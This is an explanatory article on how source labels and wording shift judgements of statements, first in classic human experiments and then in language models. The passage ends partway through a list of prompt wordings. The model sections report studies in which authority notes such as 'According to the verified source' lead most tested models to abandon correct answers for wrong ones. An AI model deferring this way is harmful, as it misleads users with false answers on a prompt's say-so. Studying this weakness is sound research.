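# How source labels and wording change judgements of a statement, in people and in language models

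## The basic experiment and what "inherit" would mean

People judge a statement partly by who made it and partly by how it is worded. Psychologists have measured this since the 1940s and 1950s, when Carl Hovland and his colleagues, later at Yale University, began to test how a speaker's reputation affects what listeners believe. In recent years researchers have run the same kind of test on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of these models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, also rate a text differently when it is attributed to a different source or reworded without changing its meaning. Whether they picked this up from the people whose writing they learned from is a separate and harder question.

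### One text, two labels

In most of the research, the experimenter keeps a text fixed and changes only the source label, the line that names the text's author. Raters score the text under one label, under another, or with no source named (the blind condition). The source effect is the rating under a label minus the rating in the blind condition or under another label. Since the text is identical, any difference beyond chance must come from the label.

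Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, applied the design on a large scale. Four models wrote 4,800 short opinion statements on 24 topics, from mask rules to Taiwan's sovereignty, and then rated their agreement with every statement on a scale from 0 to 1. The request either included the phrase "written by" and a source, such as "a person from France" or the name of a model, or omitted the phrase in the blind condition. Each model rated each statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

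Studies of people can rarely show the same person the same text under different labels. Someone who has just rated a text as a professor's work will recognise it when it comes back as a student's, so experimenters usually show each label to a different group and compare the averages. A language model can be given the same text under each label in separate requests, with no record of the earlier ones.

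Averages need some care in either case. Suppose raters score three statements out of 100:

| Statement | Blind | Under the label | Source effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 74 | −6 |
| Second | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Third | 60 | 48 | −12 |

The label left the second statement's rating unchanged and lowered the third's by 12 points, so its effect depends on the content. On its own, the mean source effect of −6 would look like a mild general dislike of the source. *Causal quartets* (2023) illustrates the same point with four graphs that share an average effect of 0.1, including one with a constant effect and one with occasional large effects.

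Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a total score. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave models multiple-choice reasoning questions and then changed the identifiers of the answer options. GPT-4o scored 39 out of 50 on the objective questions both times, but 11 of its answers changed: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Four answers also changed when they sent the original request again unaltered. A model's output is partly random, so a researcher has to know how much ratings vary between identical requests before attributing a difference to a label.

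Testing whether a label's effect depends on the text takes at least two sources, A and B, and two texts, 1 and 2. Write A1 for the rating of text 1 under source A, and so on. The interaction is then

(A1 − B1) − (A2 − B2).

Suppose raters like A better and add ten points to anything that carries its name. Both brackets then equal 10, and the interaction is zero. The same holds for a preference of any size, if every rating is the sum of a part for the text and a part for the source. The text's part cancels inside each bracket, leaving the same preference for A over B in both, and subtracting one bracket from the other removes it. A nonzero value must therefore come from something about the pairing of source and text.

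For example, raters might give a text that calls for lower taxes 70 when it is attributed to A, a conservative politician, and 50 when it is attributed to B, a socialist. They might give a text that calls for more public spending 45 under A and 65 under B. The interaction is then 20 − (−20) = 40, although both politicians have the same average rating, 57.5. These raters reward source-content fit, meaning how well a statement matches what one would expect its named source to say.

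The arithmetic assumes that liking a source adds the same number of points everywhere on the scale. This fails near the top, where a text that scores 96 blind has only four points left to gain. The problem matters in practice because the average blind ratings in Germani and Spitale's experiment were mostly above 0.9. A ceiling can shrink a preference for A but cannot reverse it into a preference for B. An interaction in which the favoured source switches from one text to the other is therefore much better evidence than one in which the gap only narrows.

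### What the rating measures

Experiments use different ratings, and a source label may change one without changing another. An agreement rating measures how much the rater agrees with a statement. A credibility rating measures how believable or reliable the statement, or its source, seems. An argument-strength rating measures how well the reasons support the conclusion, regardless of who makes the argument. A rater can agree with a conclusion but think the argument for it is weak. Attributing a claim about solvents to a chemist may give raters some reason to believe it, but no reason to think the stated premises support it any better.

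A bias towards agreeing with whatever statement the prompt presents also affects models' agreement ratings, according to *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2026). A rating of 0.9 therefore means little on its own. Subtracting the blind rating removes this bias, at least to the extent that it is equally strong in both conditions.

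An effect on ratings also does not establish an effect on decisions. In another experiment, Satla and Nagaraj told models either that they had written an answer themselves or that another model had. The "own" label raised the reliability rating by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale, averaged over 40 model versions. But when the task was to correct wrong answers, all 34 versions in the matched comparison corrected every one under both labels. (Because no errors remained, the test could not show a small difference.) Source deference, which means changing an answer because a named source endorses another one, needs to be measured separately.

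A rating also does not show a lasting change of opinion. To test for one in people, the experimenter would have to ask again weeks later. This test does not apply to a model in the usual set-up, because answering a request does not change its stored parameters. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, for example, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) ran hundreds of separate sessions that shared no history and treated each as a new participant.

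### Source labels and the two kinds of framing

The same design works with two wordings instead of two labels. Equivalence framing states one fact in two logically equivalent ways, such as "90% of patients survive" and "10% of patients die". Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, identifies the principle at stake as description invariance, the requirement that a preference should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions a person is given. The framed item may be a single quality, as when beef is labelled 80% lean or 20% fat. It may be a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, with the outcomes given as lives saved or lives lost. Or it may be the reason for an act, stated as the benefit of doing it or the harm of not doing it.

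Journalists and political scientists often use "framing" to mean emphasis framing, which draws attention to different considerations, rather than equivalence framing. For example, a speaker can present government aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a public expense. A reader can respond differently to the two versions without breaking any rule of logic. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, in which about 60% dealt with emphasis and about 20% with equivalence.

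A source label differs from both kinds of framing, although Germani and Spitale call their source labels "source framing". A label leaves the text's wording and facts unchanged and adds one new fact, the author's identity, which may or may not deserve weight. An equivalent wording adds no fact, at least apparently, so many have treated equivalence effects as plain errors. Kühberger thinks the charge of irrationality goes too far.

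### How a language model comes to give a rating

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it learns from a huge body of mostly human writing to predict the next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the parameters so that the piece that actually came next becomes more probable. To generate text, the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares this to rolling a die with billions of sides, where likelier words occupy more sides.

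This stage produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably do anything else. Given a statement and the question "How far do you agree?", it may answer with a number, or it may write more survey questions.

Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers train it on example requests with suitable answers (instruction tuning) and then reward the kinds of answer they want, often based on human preferences. Improvements in what models can do come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific report of that name.

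A source effect in a finished chatbot could have at least two origins. Germani and Spitale consider both as explanations for their own results. They write that the models may have learned associations between countries and opinions, or that post-training may have rewarded them for seeming politically sensitive.

To get a rating, the researcher writes a prompt that contains the text, the label if there is one, and an instruction such as to reply with a number to two decimal places. The model generates its reply as it does any other text, and incidental features of the prompt affect it. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, asked GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 to judge how similar things were, and found that the order of the items and the letters or names attached to them shifted the answers. Telling the models that the order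 and names were random did not remove these effects. A researcher who tries only one prompt layout may therefore end up measuring the effect of that layout.

### Similar effect, same pattern, common cause

Talk of models "inheriting" human biases runs together claims that need quite different evidence.

The most modest meaning of "inherit" is that models show a similar effect to people. A label that raises people's ratings also raises models' ratings. The paired design can establish this if there is a human result to compare with, but a match in direction is easy to get. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a comparison with 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects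 that had *not* been significant in people. Some of those human null results may reflect small samples. Still, a model that reacts to nearly every label and wording will also react to the ones that affect people, so a fair test must include some that don't affect people.

A stronger claim is that the effect has the same pattern across items and labels, so that those with the most effect on people's ratings also have the most effect on models' ratings. To test this, the researcher must have people and models rate the same statements under the same labels, then compare the source effects, including interactions, item by item. Models match people less often at this level. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports, from replication work on GPT-4, that the model reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions.

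Comparing raw ratings cannot show whether a model has the same source effect as people. Suppose the ratings in the table above came from people, and a model gave ratings of 80, 70 and 60 whatever the label. Its ratings would correlate at 0.93 with the people's labelled ratings, but its source effect would be zero. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes a similar result with real data, in which eight models rescored student essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores (0.73) gave only a modest estimate of the programme's effect, while the largest estimate came from a model with a correlation of 0.65.

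Familiar test items can also mislead, because a model's training text may have included them along with the usual answers. Evidence for a shared pattern should therefore come from new items. Earlier researchers had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's and people's moral ratings of 464 published scenarios. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these scenarios and changed a word or two in each to shift the meaning. In one, a person cut off an elder's beard "to shame him", which they changed to "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82.

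A model inherits an effect if it shows the effect *because* it learned it from human-written text. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) write in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that models have "acquired the many biases of the species that created them". But they reject the idea that models merely mirror their data, because many effects are larger in models than in people and some, such as a preference for text written by AI, are unlikely to come from the data. An inherited effect need not match the human one exactly, since post-training could exaggerate or suppress what the model learned in pretraining. Nor does a close match prove inheritance. To separate the causes, Marin-Llobet and colleagues want developers to release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive stages of training.

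The most direct evidence would come from changing the training text itself, as linguists already do to study grammar. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) describes training models with the same starting state and learning objective on bodies of text that differ in one targeted way, then comparing how the models behave. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) calls this method "controlled rearing" or "filtered corpus training". The experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) applied the same idea beyond grammar, changing models' later behaviour by adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text.

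For source effects, one would train one model on ordinary text and a twin on the same text without the passages in which people defer to experts, then run the paired design on both. If the effect disappeared in the twin, those passages would be the cause. If it survived, the result would be less clear, because the twin might have learned deference from the remaining text. *Rewriting History* (2025), which added and removed documents about particular facts, found that removal does not always prevent learning. The experiment would also be expensive. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, call pretraining one model on several bodies of text "costly and unrealistic" and instead swap the post-training data between models, which is cheaper.

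Even if an experiment of this kind succeeded, it would still have to establish which human text caused the effect. Yechiam and Tarabeih told two models about two equally valuable currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people choose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. That choice shows only that people prefer more money, but the models then favoured Tenits. Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave models scientific abstracts about loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The models showed more loss aversion when the abstract reported a stronger effect, although the papers plainly described it as a bias. These effects came from the prompt, not from training. But pretraining text includes decades of psychology papers on how people defer to experts, and a model could have learned to defer from those. Human writing would still be the cause, but a filter that removed every deferential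 passage would leave those papers in.

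## Expert and prestigious sources: what they do to people's ratings

Psychologists first studied source labels as "prestige suggestion". They wanted to explain why people adopt opinions without examining them, and many supposed that admiration for an author simply transfers to the text. In *An Experimental Study of Stereotypes*, Muzafer Sherif (1935) had people rank sixteen passages, labelled with their authors' names, by how much they liked them. He compared these rankings with the same people's rankings of the authors. He also asked whether they had tried to ignore the names, for instance by covering them up.

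### Lorge's quotations

Irving Lorge applied the method to politics in a 1936 study. Solomon Asch re-examined that study in detail in *The Doctrine of Suggestion, Prestige and Imitation in Social Psychology* (1948), using original data that Lorge gave him.

In 1934 Lorge tested 99 unemployed adults working for New York City's Emergency Relief Bureau. They first rated how much they respected the political opinions of public figures, newspapers and organisations. Then they rated how much they agreed with 50 short quotations. Two names followed each quotation, and the participants had to pick the true author. Two weeks to a month later they rated the quotations again, this time with only the true author's name.

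Participants who had guessed the wrong author therefore rated the same quotation under two names. One quotation said that people with and without property have always formed "two distinct classes". Suppose a participant credited it to Karl Marx and later learned that it came from John Adams, the second US president. This participant had rated Marx 5 and Adams 3 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). If the quotation's rating then went from 4 to 2, it improved by two points, the same as the difference between the ratings of the two men.

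Across the whole group, agreement tended to rise when the true author was more respected than the guessed one, and to fall when he was less respected. Agreement generally changed more when the difference in respect was larger. Lorge concluded that esteem for an author raises a quotation's rating "regardless of the merit of the quotations".

Asch showed that the effect was modest. Respect for the two authors could differ by up to four points, but the average change in a quotation's rating never much exceeded one point. In 583 cases, a participant had rated the guessed author and the true author equally for respect, so prestige could not have caused any change, yet the quotation's rating still changed in half of these cases. Whether the new author was more, less or equally respected, ratings most often stayed the same.

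Lorge had no blind condition. His data also came disproportionately from less informed readers and from passages that either author could have written. People who knew their politics tended to pick the right author the first time, so they never saw the label change, and quotations with an obvious author dropped out of the data in the same way.

### Asch's reply: a different object of judgement

In his main objection, Asch proposed that readers use the author's name to work out what a statement means, and then judge that meaning. On this view, the name produces a change "in the object of judgment, rather than in the judgment of the object". On the account he attributes to Lorge, the statement's meaning stays fixed, and the reader's liking for the author raises or lowers its rating regardless of content. A respected name should then raise the rating of any statement equally, even two that contradict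 each other.

The usual example from this dispute is Thomas Jefferson's remark that a little rebellion now and then is a good thing. A reader may take "rebellion" to mean vigorous political protest when the remark is attributed to Jefferson, but armed revolution when it is attributed to Lenin. Someone who approves of protest and disapproves of revolution can therefore rate the two versions very differently without being swayed by prestige.

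Asch tested the idea by showing college students a passage by Eric Johnston, the president of the US Chamber of Commerce. In it, Johnston declared that the old capitalism of low wages, unregulated competition and hostility to unions was gone forever. One group saw Johnston's name on the passage, and another saw the name of Harry Bridges, a well-known union leader. Asch asked the students to explain in their own words what the passage meant.

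Students who saw Bridges's name read the statement as an account of what labour had won and a resolve to defend it. One thought it probably came from a speech to persuade people to join a union. Students who saw Johnston's name read it as a policy for enlightened business that would let capitalism survive. Six of the 35 students in Johnston's group did not believe that he had written it, while nobody doubted that Bridges had. These readers were checking the label against the text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that prestige acts automatically.

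Asch also went through Lorge's quotations one by one. For each, Lorge had calculated the correlation between changes in its rating and changes in respect for the author. It was 0.66 for a passage about "unscrupulous money changers", whose possible authors were Franklin Roosevelt and the communist leader Earl Browder. It was 0.01 for a passage denouncing a "small parasitic capitalistic class", which had the same two possible authors. Asch's explanation was that the second passage is so explicit that no author could change its meaning. This is plausible, but the low correlation is weak evidence for it, because only 13 participants had credited that passage to Roosevelt and so hardly anyone saw its label change.

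### What would tell the two accounts apart

A nonzero interaction between source and text counts against the simple account that Asch attacked, in which prestige raises the ratings of every text equally. It does not establish Asch's own account, in which the source changes what the text means to the reader. A reader may take a claim about solvents to mean the same thing from a chemist as from a poet and still believe it more from the chemist. That reader treats the label as evidence that the claim is true, and the label changes neither the meaning of the text nor the reader's feelings about it.

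Asch's interviews do not settle the question either. Asking students to explain a passage with the author's name in front of them encourages them to refer to the author. The interviews also do not show whether students interpreted the passage before judging it. A student who dislikes Bridges might reject the passage first and then find a meaning that justifies the rejection.

A better test would hold the statement's meaning constant, for example by adding a sentence to Jefferson's remark to make clear that "rebellion" here means peaceful protest. If Asch was right, the gap between the Jefferson and Lenin versions should then shrink or disappear. If readers are reacting to the name, it should remain. The experimenter could also have readers paraphrase the text before they learn who wrote it. Asch pointed out that a strict test of the prestige account would remove any connection between the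 source and the subject of the statement. Experimenters always attributed political statements to political figures. If ratings depend only on how much readers like the source, a popular athlete's name should raise ratings of a remark about wages as much as an equally popular senator's.

Both accounts can also be true, but of different readers or texts. Asch did not deny that blind prestige exists, only that these experiments had found it. Lorge told Asch that he had never meant to deny that meanings change.

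### Persuasion, and what is left after four weeks

Lorge's participants could see an author's name whenever they gave a rating. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) asked whether a source changes the opinions people express afterwards, when nobody mentions the source.

Their participants were history students at Yale. Five days before the experiment, the students answered what looked like a general opinion survey, which included questions on four current topics and asked how trustworthy they found a long list of sources. Hovland then came to the class as a guest lecturer and handed out booklets with one article on each topic. Each article had a version for and a version against, which used much the same facts. Either version could be attributed at the end to a trusted or a distrusted source.

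The table shows the percentage of students who had called each source trustworthy. It also shows the net change of opinion right after reading, which is the percentage of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position minus the percentage in which a student moved away from it.

| Topic | Trusted source | Distrusted source | Net change, trusted | Net change, distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
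| Selling antihistamines without prescription | *New England Journal of Biology and Medicine* (94.7%) | A mass-circulation picture magazine (5.9%) | 22.6 | 13.3 |
| Whether an atomic submarine is feasible | Robert Oppenheimer, physicist (93.7%) | *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper (1.3%) | 36.0 | 0.0 |
| Whether the steel industry caused the steel shortage | *Bulletin of National Resources Planning Board* (80.9%) | A right-wing newspaper columnist (17.0%) | 22.9 | −3.8 |
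| Whether television will close cinemas | *Fortune* magazine (89.2%) | A film-gossip columnist (21.2%) | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| All topics | | | 23.0 | 6.6 |

On average, the trusted sources changed opinions more than three times as often as the untrusted ones. For the cinema article, the untrusted source changed opinions slightly more often, perhaps because students saw a film-gossip columnist as an authority on cinemas. The figures come from the 61 students who attended all three sessions. That gives only about 30 readings for each topic and type of source, so single rows are unreliable.

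The label also affected how students judged the articles themselves. Among students who already agreed with an article, 78.3% thought its presentation was fair when the source was trusted, and 60.5% when it was distrusted. The gap was smaller among those who did not already agree, at 57.9% and 51.9%. Students were also asked whether the facts justified the conclusion, a question close to an argument-strength rating. Among those who already agreed, 71.7% said yes for a trusted source and 51.2% for a distrusted one. Among those who did not, the figures were 50.0% and 36.7%.

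Students learned about as much from an article when its source was distrusted as when it was trusted. On a quiz of four factual questions per article, they averaged 3.26 correct answers for distrusted sources and 3.36 for trusted ones. Hovland and Weiss inferred that students took in the material equally well but were less willing to accept it from a distrusted source. This is some evidence against the idea that the source completely changes what an article means to readers, although a factual quiz would miss the subtler shifts in meaning that Asch had in mind.

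Four weeks later, the students answered the same questions again without warning. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 percentage points, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4. The net change since before the experiment was now 12.3% for trusted sources and 14.0% for distrusted ones, so the trusted sources no longer had an advantage.

### The sleeper effect

Psychologists call the delayed rise in a distrusted source's influence the sleeper effect. Hovland and other colleagues had noticed something similar in the 1940s, when an army film seemed to influence soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They suspected that the soldiers had forgotten that the film was propaganda but remembered its content.

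Hovland and Weiss offered a slightly different explanation. A distrusted name gives the reader a reason to reject an argument. After some weeks the reader may still recall the name if asked, but no longer thinks of it when the topic comes up, so the rejection fades faster than the memory of the argument. With a trusted source there is no rejection to fade, so agreement only falls as the reader forgets the argument. On this explanation, reminding people of the source at the later test should restore the difference between trusted and distrusted sources, and Herbert Kelman and Hovland found in 1953 that it did.

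Later researchers had great trouble reproducing the effect, and in 1974 Gillig and Greenwald asked in a paper's title whether it was time to lay it to rest. Part of the trouble was that a gap between trusted and distrusted sources can close merely because agreement with the trusted source fades, whereas a true sleeper effect requires agreement with the distrusted source to rise. Thomas Cook and his colleagues argued that the failed experiments had never met the conditions the effect needs: the message must be persuasive in itself, the source's name must be off-putting enough to suppress that persuasion at first, and by the second test the name must have lost its influence while the message is still somewhat persuasive. When Gruder, Cook and others met these conditions in 1978, the effect appeared.

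Kumkale and Albarracín's *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004) combined the results of the available studies in a meta-analysis. Persuasion grew over time when both the arguments and the discrediting information had made a strong impression at the start. It grew more when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned about the source after reading it. The Yale booklets met this last condition by naming the author at the end of each article. Pratkanis and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about timing in 1988 after seventeen experiments, and suggested that the influence of what people learn last fades soonest.

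The sleeper effect also applies to warnings on false news. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) put warnings on false headlines and found that belief in the headlines had risen again two weeks later.

### When people look past the source

Pornpitakpan (2004) reviewed five decades of research on credibility in *The persuasiveness of source credibility*. In studies that compared only more and less credible sources, the more credible ones were generally more persuasive. But studies that also varied something else, such as the message or the audience, found that high credibility was sometimes a disadvantage. For example, Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978) found that people who already agreed with a position supported it more strongly after hearing a moderately credible source defend it than after hearing a highly credible one. They suggested that people think of their own supporting arguments when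 a less credible source defends their side, but feel no need to when an expert does.

Two theories from the 1980s try to explain when people rely on the source of a message and when they rely on its arguments. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, this depends on whether readers are willing and able to think about the message. Readers who are both take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route: they examine the arguments and form an opinion based on their own thoughts for or against them. Readers who lack the interest, time or knowledge take the peripheral route and rely on a shortcut, such as the assumption that experts are usually right. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments, and it comes in degrees.

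Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model has much the same two processes but allows them to operate at the same time. A reader wants a certain amount of confidence before settling on a judgement, and a rule of thumb like "trust experts" provides some with almost no effort. If that is enough, the reader stops there. Otherwise the reader studies the arguments, and the source's effect then depends on those arguments. Clear arguments that contradict the rule of thumb will outweigh it, while arguments that support the same judgement may add to its effect. Ambiguous arguments can be interpreted in light of the source, so the source can still influence a reader who studies them carefully.

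Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman tested the basic prediction in 1981. Students heard a proposal to make undergraduates pass a comprehensive examination to graduate. Some believed their university might introduce it the following year, and others believed it was ten years away. The proposal came from either an expert commission on higher education or a high-school class, and its arguments were either strong or weak. Students who thought the examination could affect them responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the source mattered more to the others.

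Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, gave students a description of a telephone answering machine, attributed either to a respected consumer magazine or to a discount store's sales material. Students who thought their judgement was unimportant relied largely on the source. Those who thought it was important relied on the description when it clearly favoured or disfavoured the machine. When the description was mixed, the source influenced them too, partly by making their thoughts about the machine more or less favourable. This is close to what Asch described, except that here the source changes how readers weigh the features and need not change what the words mean.

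Both theories therefore predict that a label will influence motivated readers less when the text is clear, but neither predicts that motivation removes the source effect. In the elaboration likelihood model, too, a source can bias an attentive reader's thoughts, change how much the reader thinks, or serve as an argument itself. The theory is difficult to refute because almost any result can be explained afterwards by one of these roles. A 2010 meta-analysis by Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel found that source credibility mattered most when people had no earlier opinion on the topic and could not form one from the message alone, and that its influence then decayed quickly.

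### Nonsense from a scientist and from a guru

In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) showed 10,195 people in 24 countries statements that nobody could evaluate. They made the two statements, each under 40 words, with an online generator that strings New Age buzzwords into grammatical but meaningless sentences.

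Every participant read two statements, one attributed to "a scientific authority in the field of particle physics" and the other to "a spiritual authority in world religions". The researchers had invented both sources. The scientist appeared in an old-fashioned suit in front of a blackboard full of equations, and the guru in robes against a purple galaxy. The researchers varied which statement went with which source, and in what order, so that differences between the two texts would cancel out. Participants then rated each statement's credibility from 1 to 7.

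The scientist's statement scored 0.70 points higher than the guru's on average. It scored higher in all 24 countries, with the smallest gaps in Japan, China and India. Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest that this guru may fit Eastern traditions better, but they are wary of comparing countries because they recruited participants differently across them.

Seeing both sources might have led people to guess what the experiment was about. To check this, the researchers analysed only the first statement each person read, and so compared separate groups of people. In this analysis, the gap grew to 0.83.

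The researchers had not predicted an overall preference for the scientist, because they expected religious people to favour the guru and non-religious people to favour the scientist, with no difference on average. Religiosity did matter, but less than they expected. The scientist's lead shrank by 0.21 points for each standard deviation (a measure of spread) above average religiosity. If that trend were a straight line, the guru would draw level only among people more than three standard deviations above average, and hardly anyone is that religious. More religious people rated both sources higher, especially the guru.

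Although 76% of participants rated the scientist's nonsense at or above the middle of the scale, against 55% for the guru's, they were not simply gullible. The most common answer was the midpoint itself, which many may have chosen to show that they could not tell. They spent slightly longer on the scientist's statement than on the guru's, 28.3 seconds against 27.0, and remembered its words about equally well, so they were not using the scientist label as a shortcut to avoid reading the text.

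Like the Yale study, this one had no neutral source, so the 0.70-point difference could be a bonus for the scientist, a penalty for the guru or both. Hoogeveen and colleagues cite another experiment in which similar nonsense seemed more profound with just the name of Aristotle or the Dalai Lama attached than with no author, which suggests that a bonus is possible. Their own label combined a profession with a photograph and a background, any of which could have contributed to the difference.

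Ratings of nonsense don't show whether Lorge or Asch is right, because under both accounts a label should have the most influence on an utterly obscure text. Nonsense has no meaning for a name to change, but a reader who assumes that a physicist must mean something may try to supply a sensible meaning. The extra reading time is at least consistent with that.

### One finance paper, a laureate and a novice

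Peer reviewers, by contrast, know the subject, have the whole paper in front of them and have agreed to assess it. If motivation and knowledge protect people from source labels, reviewers should be among the least affected.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a real finance manuscript written by two of the researchers, Vernon L. Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar, while Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, had 42. One of the researchers, an editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*, invited about 3,300 academics to review the paper. It had never appeared online, so they could not look up who had written it.

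The researchers varied whether reviewers saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name. They also varied when the name appeared. In the main comparison, the invitation was anonymous and any name appeared only on the manuscript. This matters because a name in the invitation affects who agrees to review. Of those who answered, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith, compared with 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua.

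These are the recommendations of the 313 reviewers who had received an anonymous invitation:

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

The blind condition provides a baseline that the earlier experiments lacked. Compared with that baseline, Smith's famous name lowered the rejection rate by about 26 percentage points, and Inoua's unknown name raised it by about 17. The odds that a reviewer recommended rejection were more than six times as high under Inoua's name as under Smith's.

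Reviewers also answered six standard questions about the paper, and gave higher marks on all of them when they saw Smith's name. They were more inclined to agree that the data supported the conclusions, which is close to rating the strength of the argument. They also found the figures and tables more appropriate. A change of meaning may explain part of the overall result, since an odd assumption can look like a bold idea from a laureate and a mistake from a beginner, but it doesn't easily explain the higher marks for figures and tables. Huber and colleagues think a halo effect is more likely, in which a good impression of one thing about a person spreads to everything else.

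Expertise did not protect the reviewers, as those with many citations of their own were affected as strongly as those with few. They were unlikely to be flattering Smith, because Smith would never learn who had written which report. They also knew before seeing the manuscript that their reports would be part of a study of peer review, but not what the study varied.

A dual-process theorist would probably explain this by comparing a research paper to Chaiken and Maheswaran's mixed product description. Whether a manuscript is novel and important enough to publish is a matter of judgement, and the reviewers who saw no name split almost evenly over whether to reject this one. Alternatively, busy reviewers may not think as hard as the theory assumes. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it tested only one paper. Reviewers might have judged a manuscript with an obvious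 fatal error the same way under either name.

Prestige may not account for the whole gap between Smith and Inoua, because reviewers may also have inferred something about nationality or ethnic background from the names. The disadvantage of an unknown name may also be smaller in ordinary reviewing. Reviewers who saw Inoua's name in the invitation and still accepted were milder than those who first saw it on the manuscript. In the first group, his disadvantage compared with fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained.

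*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 71 leading computer science conferences, some of which hide authors' names from reviewers. First-time contributors had a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers could see the names, after adjustment for each conference's size, age and reputation. However, the conferences chose their own review systems, so they may differ in other ways that affect newcomers.

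## Expert and "verified" sources: how far language models defer to them

The reviewers of Smith and Inoua's manuscript had to give an opinion of it. In most experiments on expert sources and language models, the researcher instead asks the model a question with a known answer, adds a note that some source favours a wrong answer, and counts how often the model switches to it. This measures the model's deference to the source, which can differ from the source's effect on how the model rates a text.

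A note can make a wrong answer more probable without making it the model's most likely answer, and counting how often the model switches answers misses that effect. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, measured the probabilities in one model, Llama 3.3 70B. They asked it yes-or-no questions about short passages and added that nine others had all given the same answer. When that answer was wrong, attributing it to experts typically multiplied its odds by about 2,900, compared with about 10 for friends.

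When a model switches from the right answer to one that a note attributes to a source, it shows that a bare attribution can outweigh whatever led the model to the right answer. It doesn't show that the model would rate the statement as more credible, since the model may have treated the note as a hint about which answer the user wants. The switch also isn't evidence about argument strength, because the note gives no reasons.

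### Eight models and a "verified source"

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind. Kumar and Chopra gave eight models trivia questions with two possible answers and asked for a short sentence in reply. Each question came in three forms. The neutral prompt had no note, as in a blind condition. The correct-source prompt began with a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is Uranus", and the wrong-source prompt began with the same note but gave the wrong answer.

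A flip means a model answered correctly under the neutral prompt but gave the wrong answer under the wrong-source prompt. For example, under the neutral prompt Qwen3.5 replied that Ophelia is a moon of Uranus, but with the wrong-source note it replied that Ophelia is a moon of Saturn.

| Model | Wrong answers with no note | Correct answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
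| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

In seven of the eight models, the note flipped between 45% and 88% of the initially correct answers. With two options, a model that guesses is right half the time. OLMo-3.1 did no better than that (first column), so many of its flips may have replaced one guess with another. Guessing cannot explain Grok's result, because 87.5% of its correct answers flipped, and only about a tenth of them would have been lucky guesses even if all its errors were unlucky ones.

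Gemini-3.1-Pro hardly ever followed the note. The researchers' program could not read an answer in nearly a quarter of the model's replies, with or without the note, so its figure is based on the rest. Kumar and Chopra still consider the result real, because the same prompts changed every other model's answers. They could not investigate why Gemini differed, because Google does not give outsiders access to the model's internal workings.

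### Which words do the work

Perhaps any note that names an answer would have had this effect. To find out, Kumar and Chopra kept the question and the wrong answer the same and varied the wording in the five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They list four levels:

1. no note
2. "One source suggests the answer might be X, not Y"
3. "It is strongly suggested that the answer is X, not Y"
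4. "According to the verified source, it is X"

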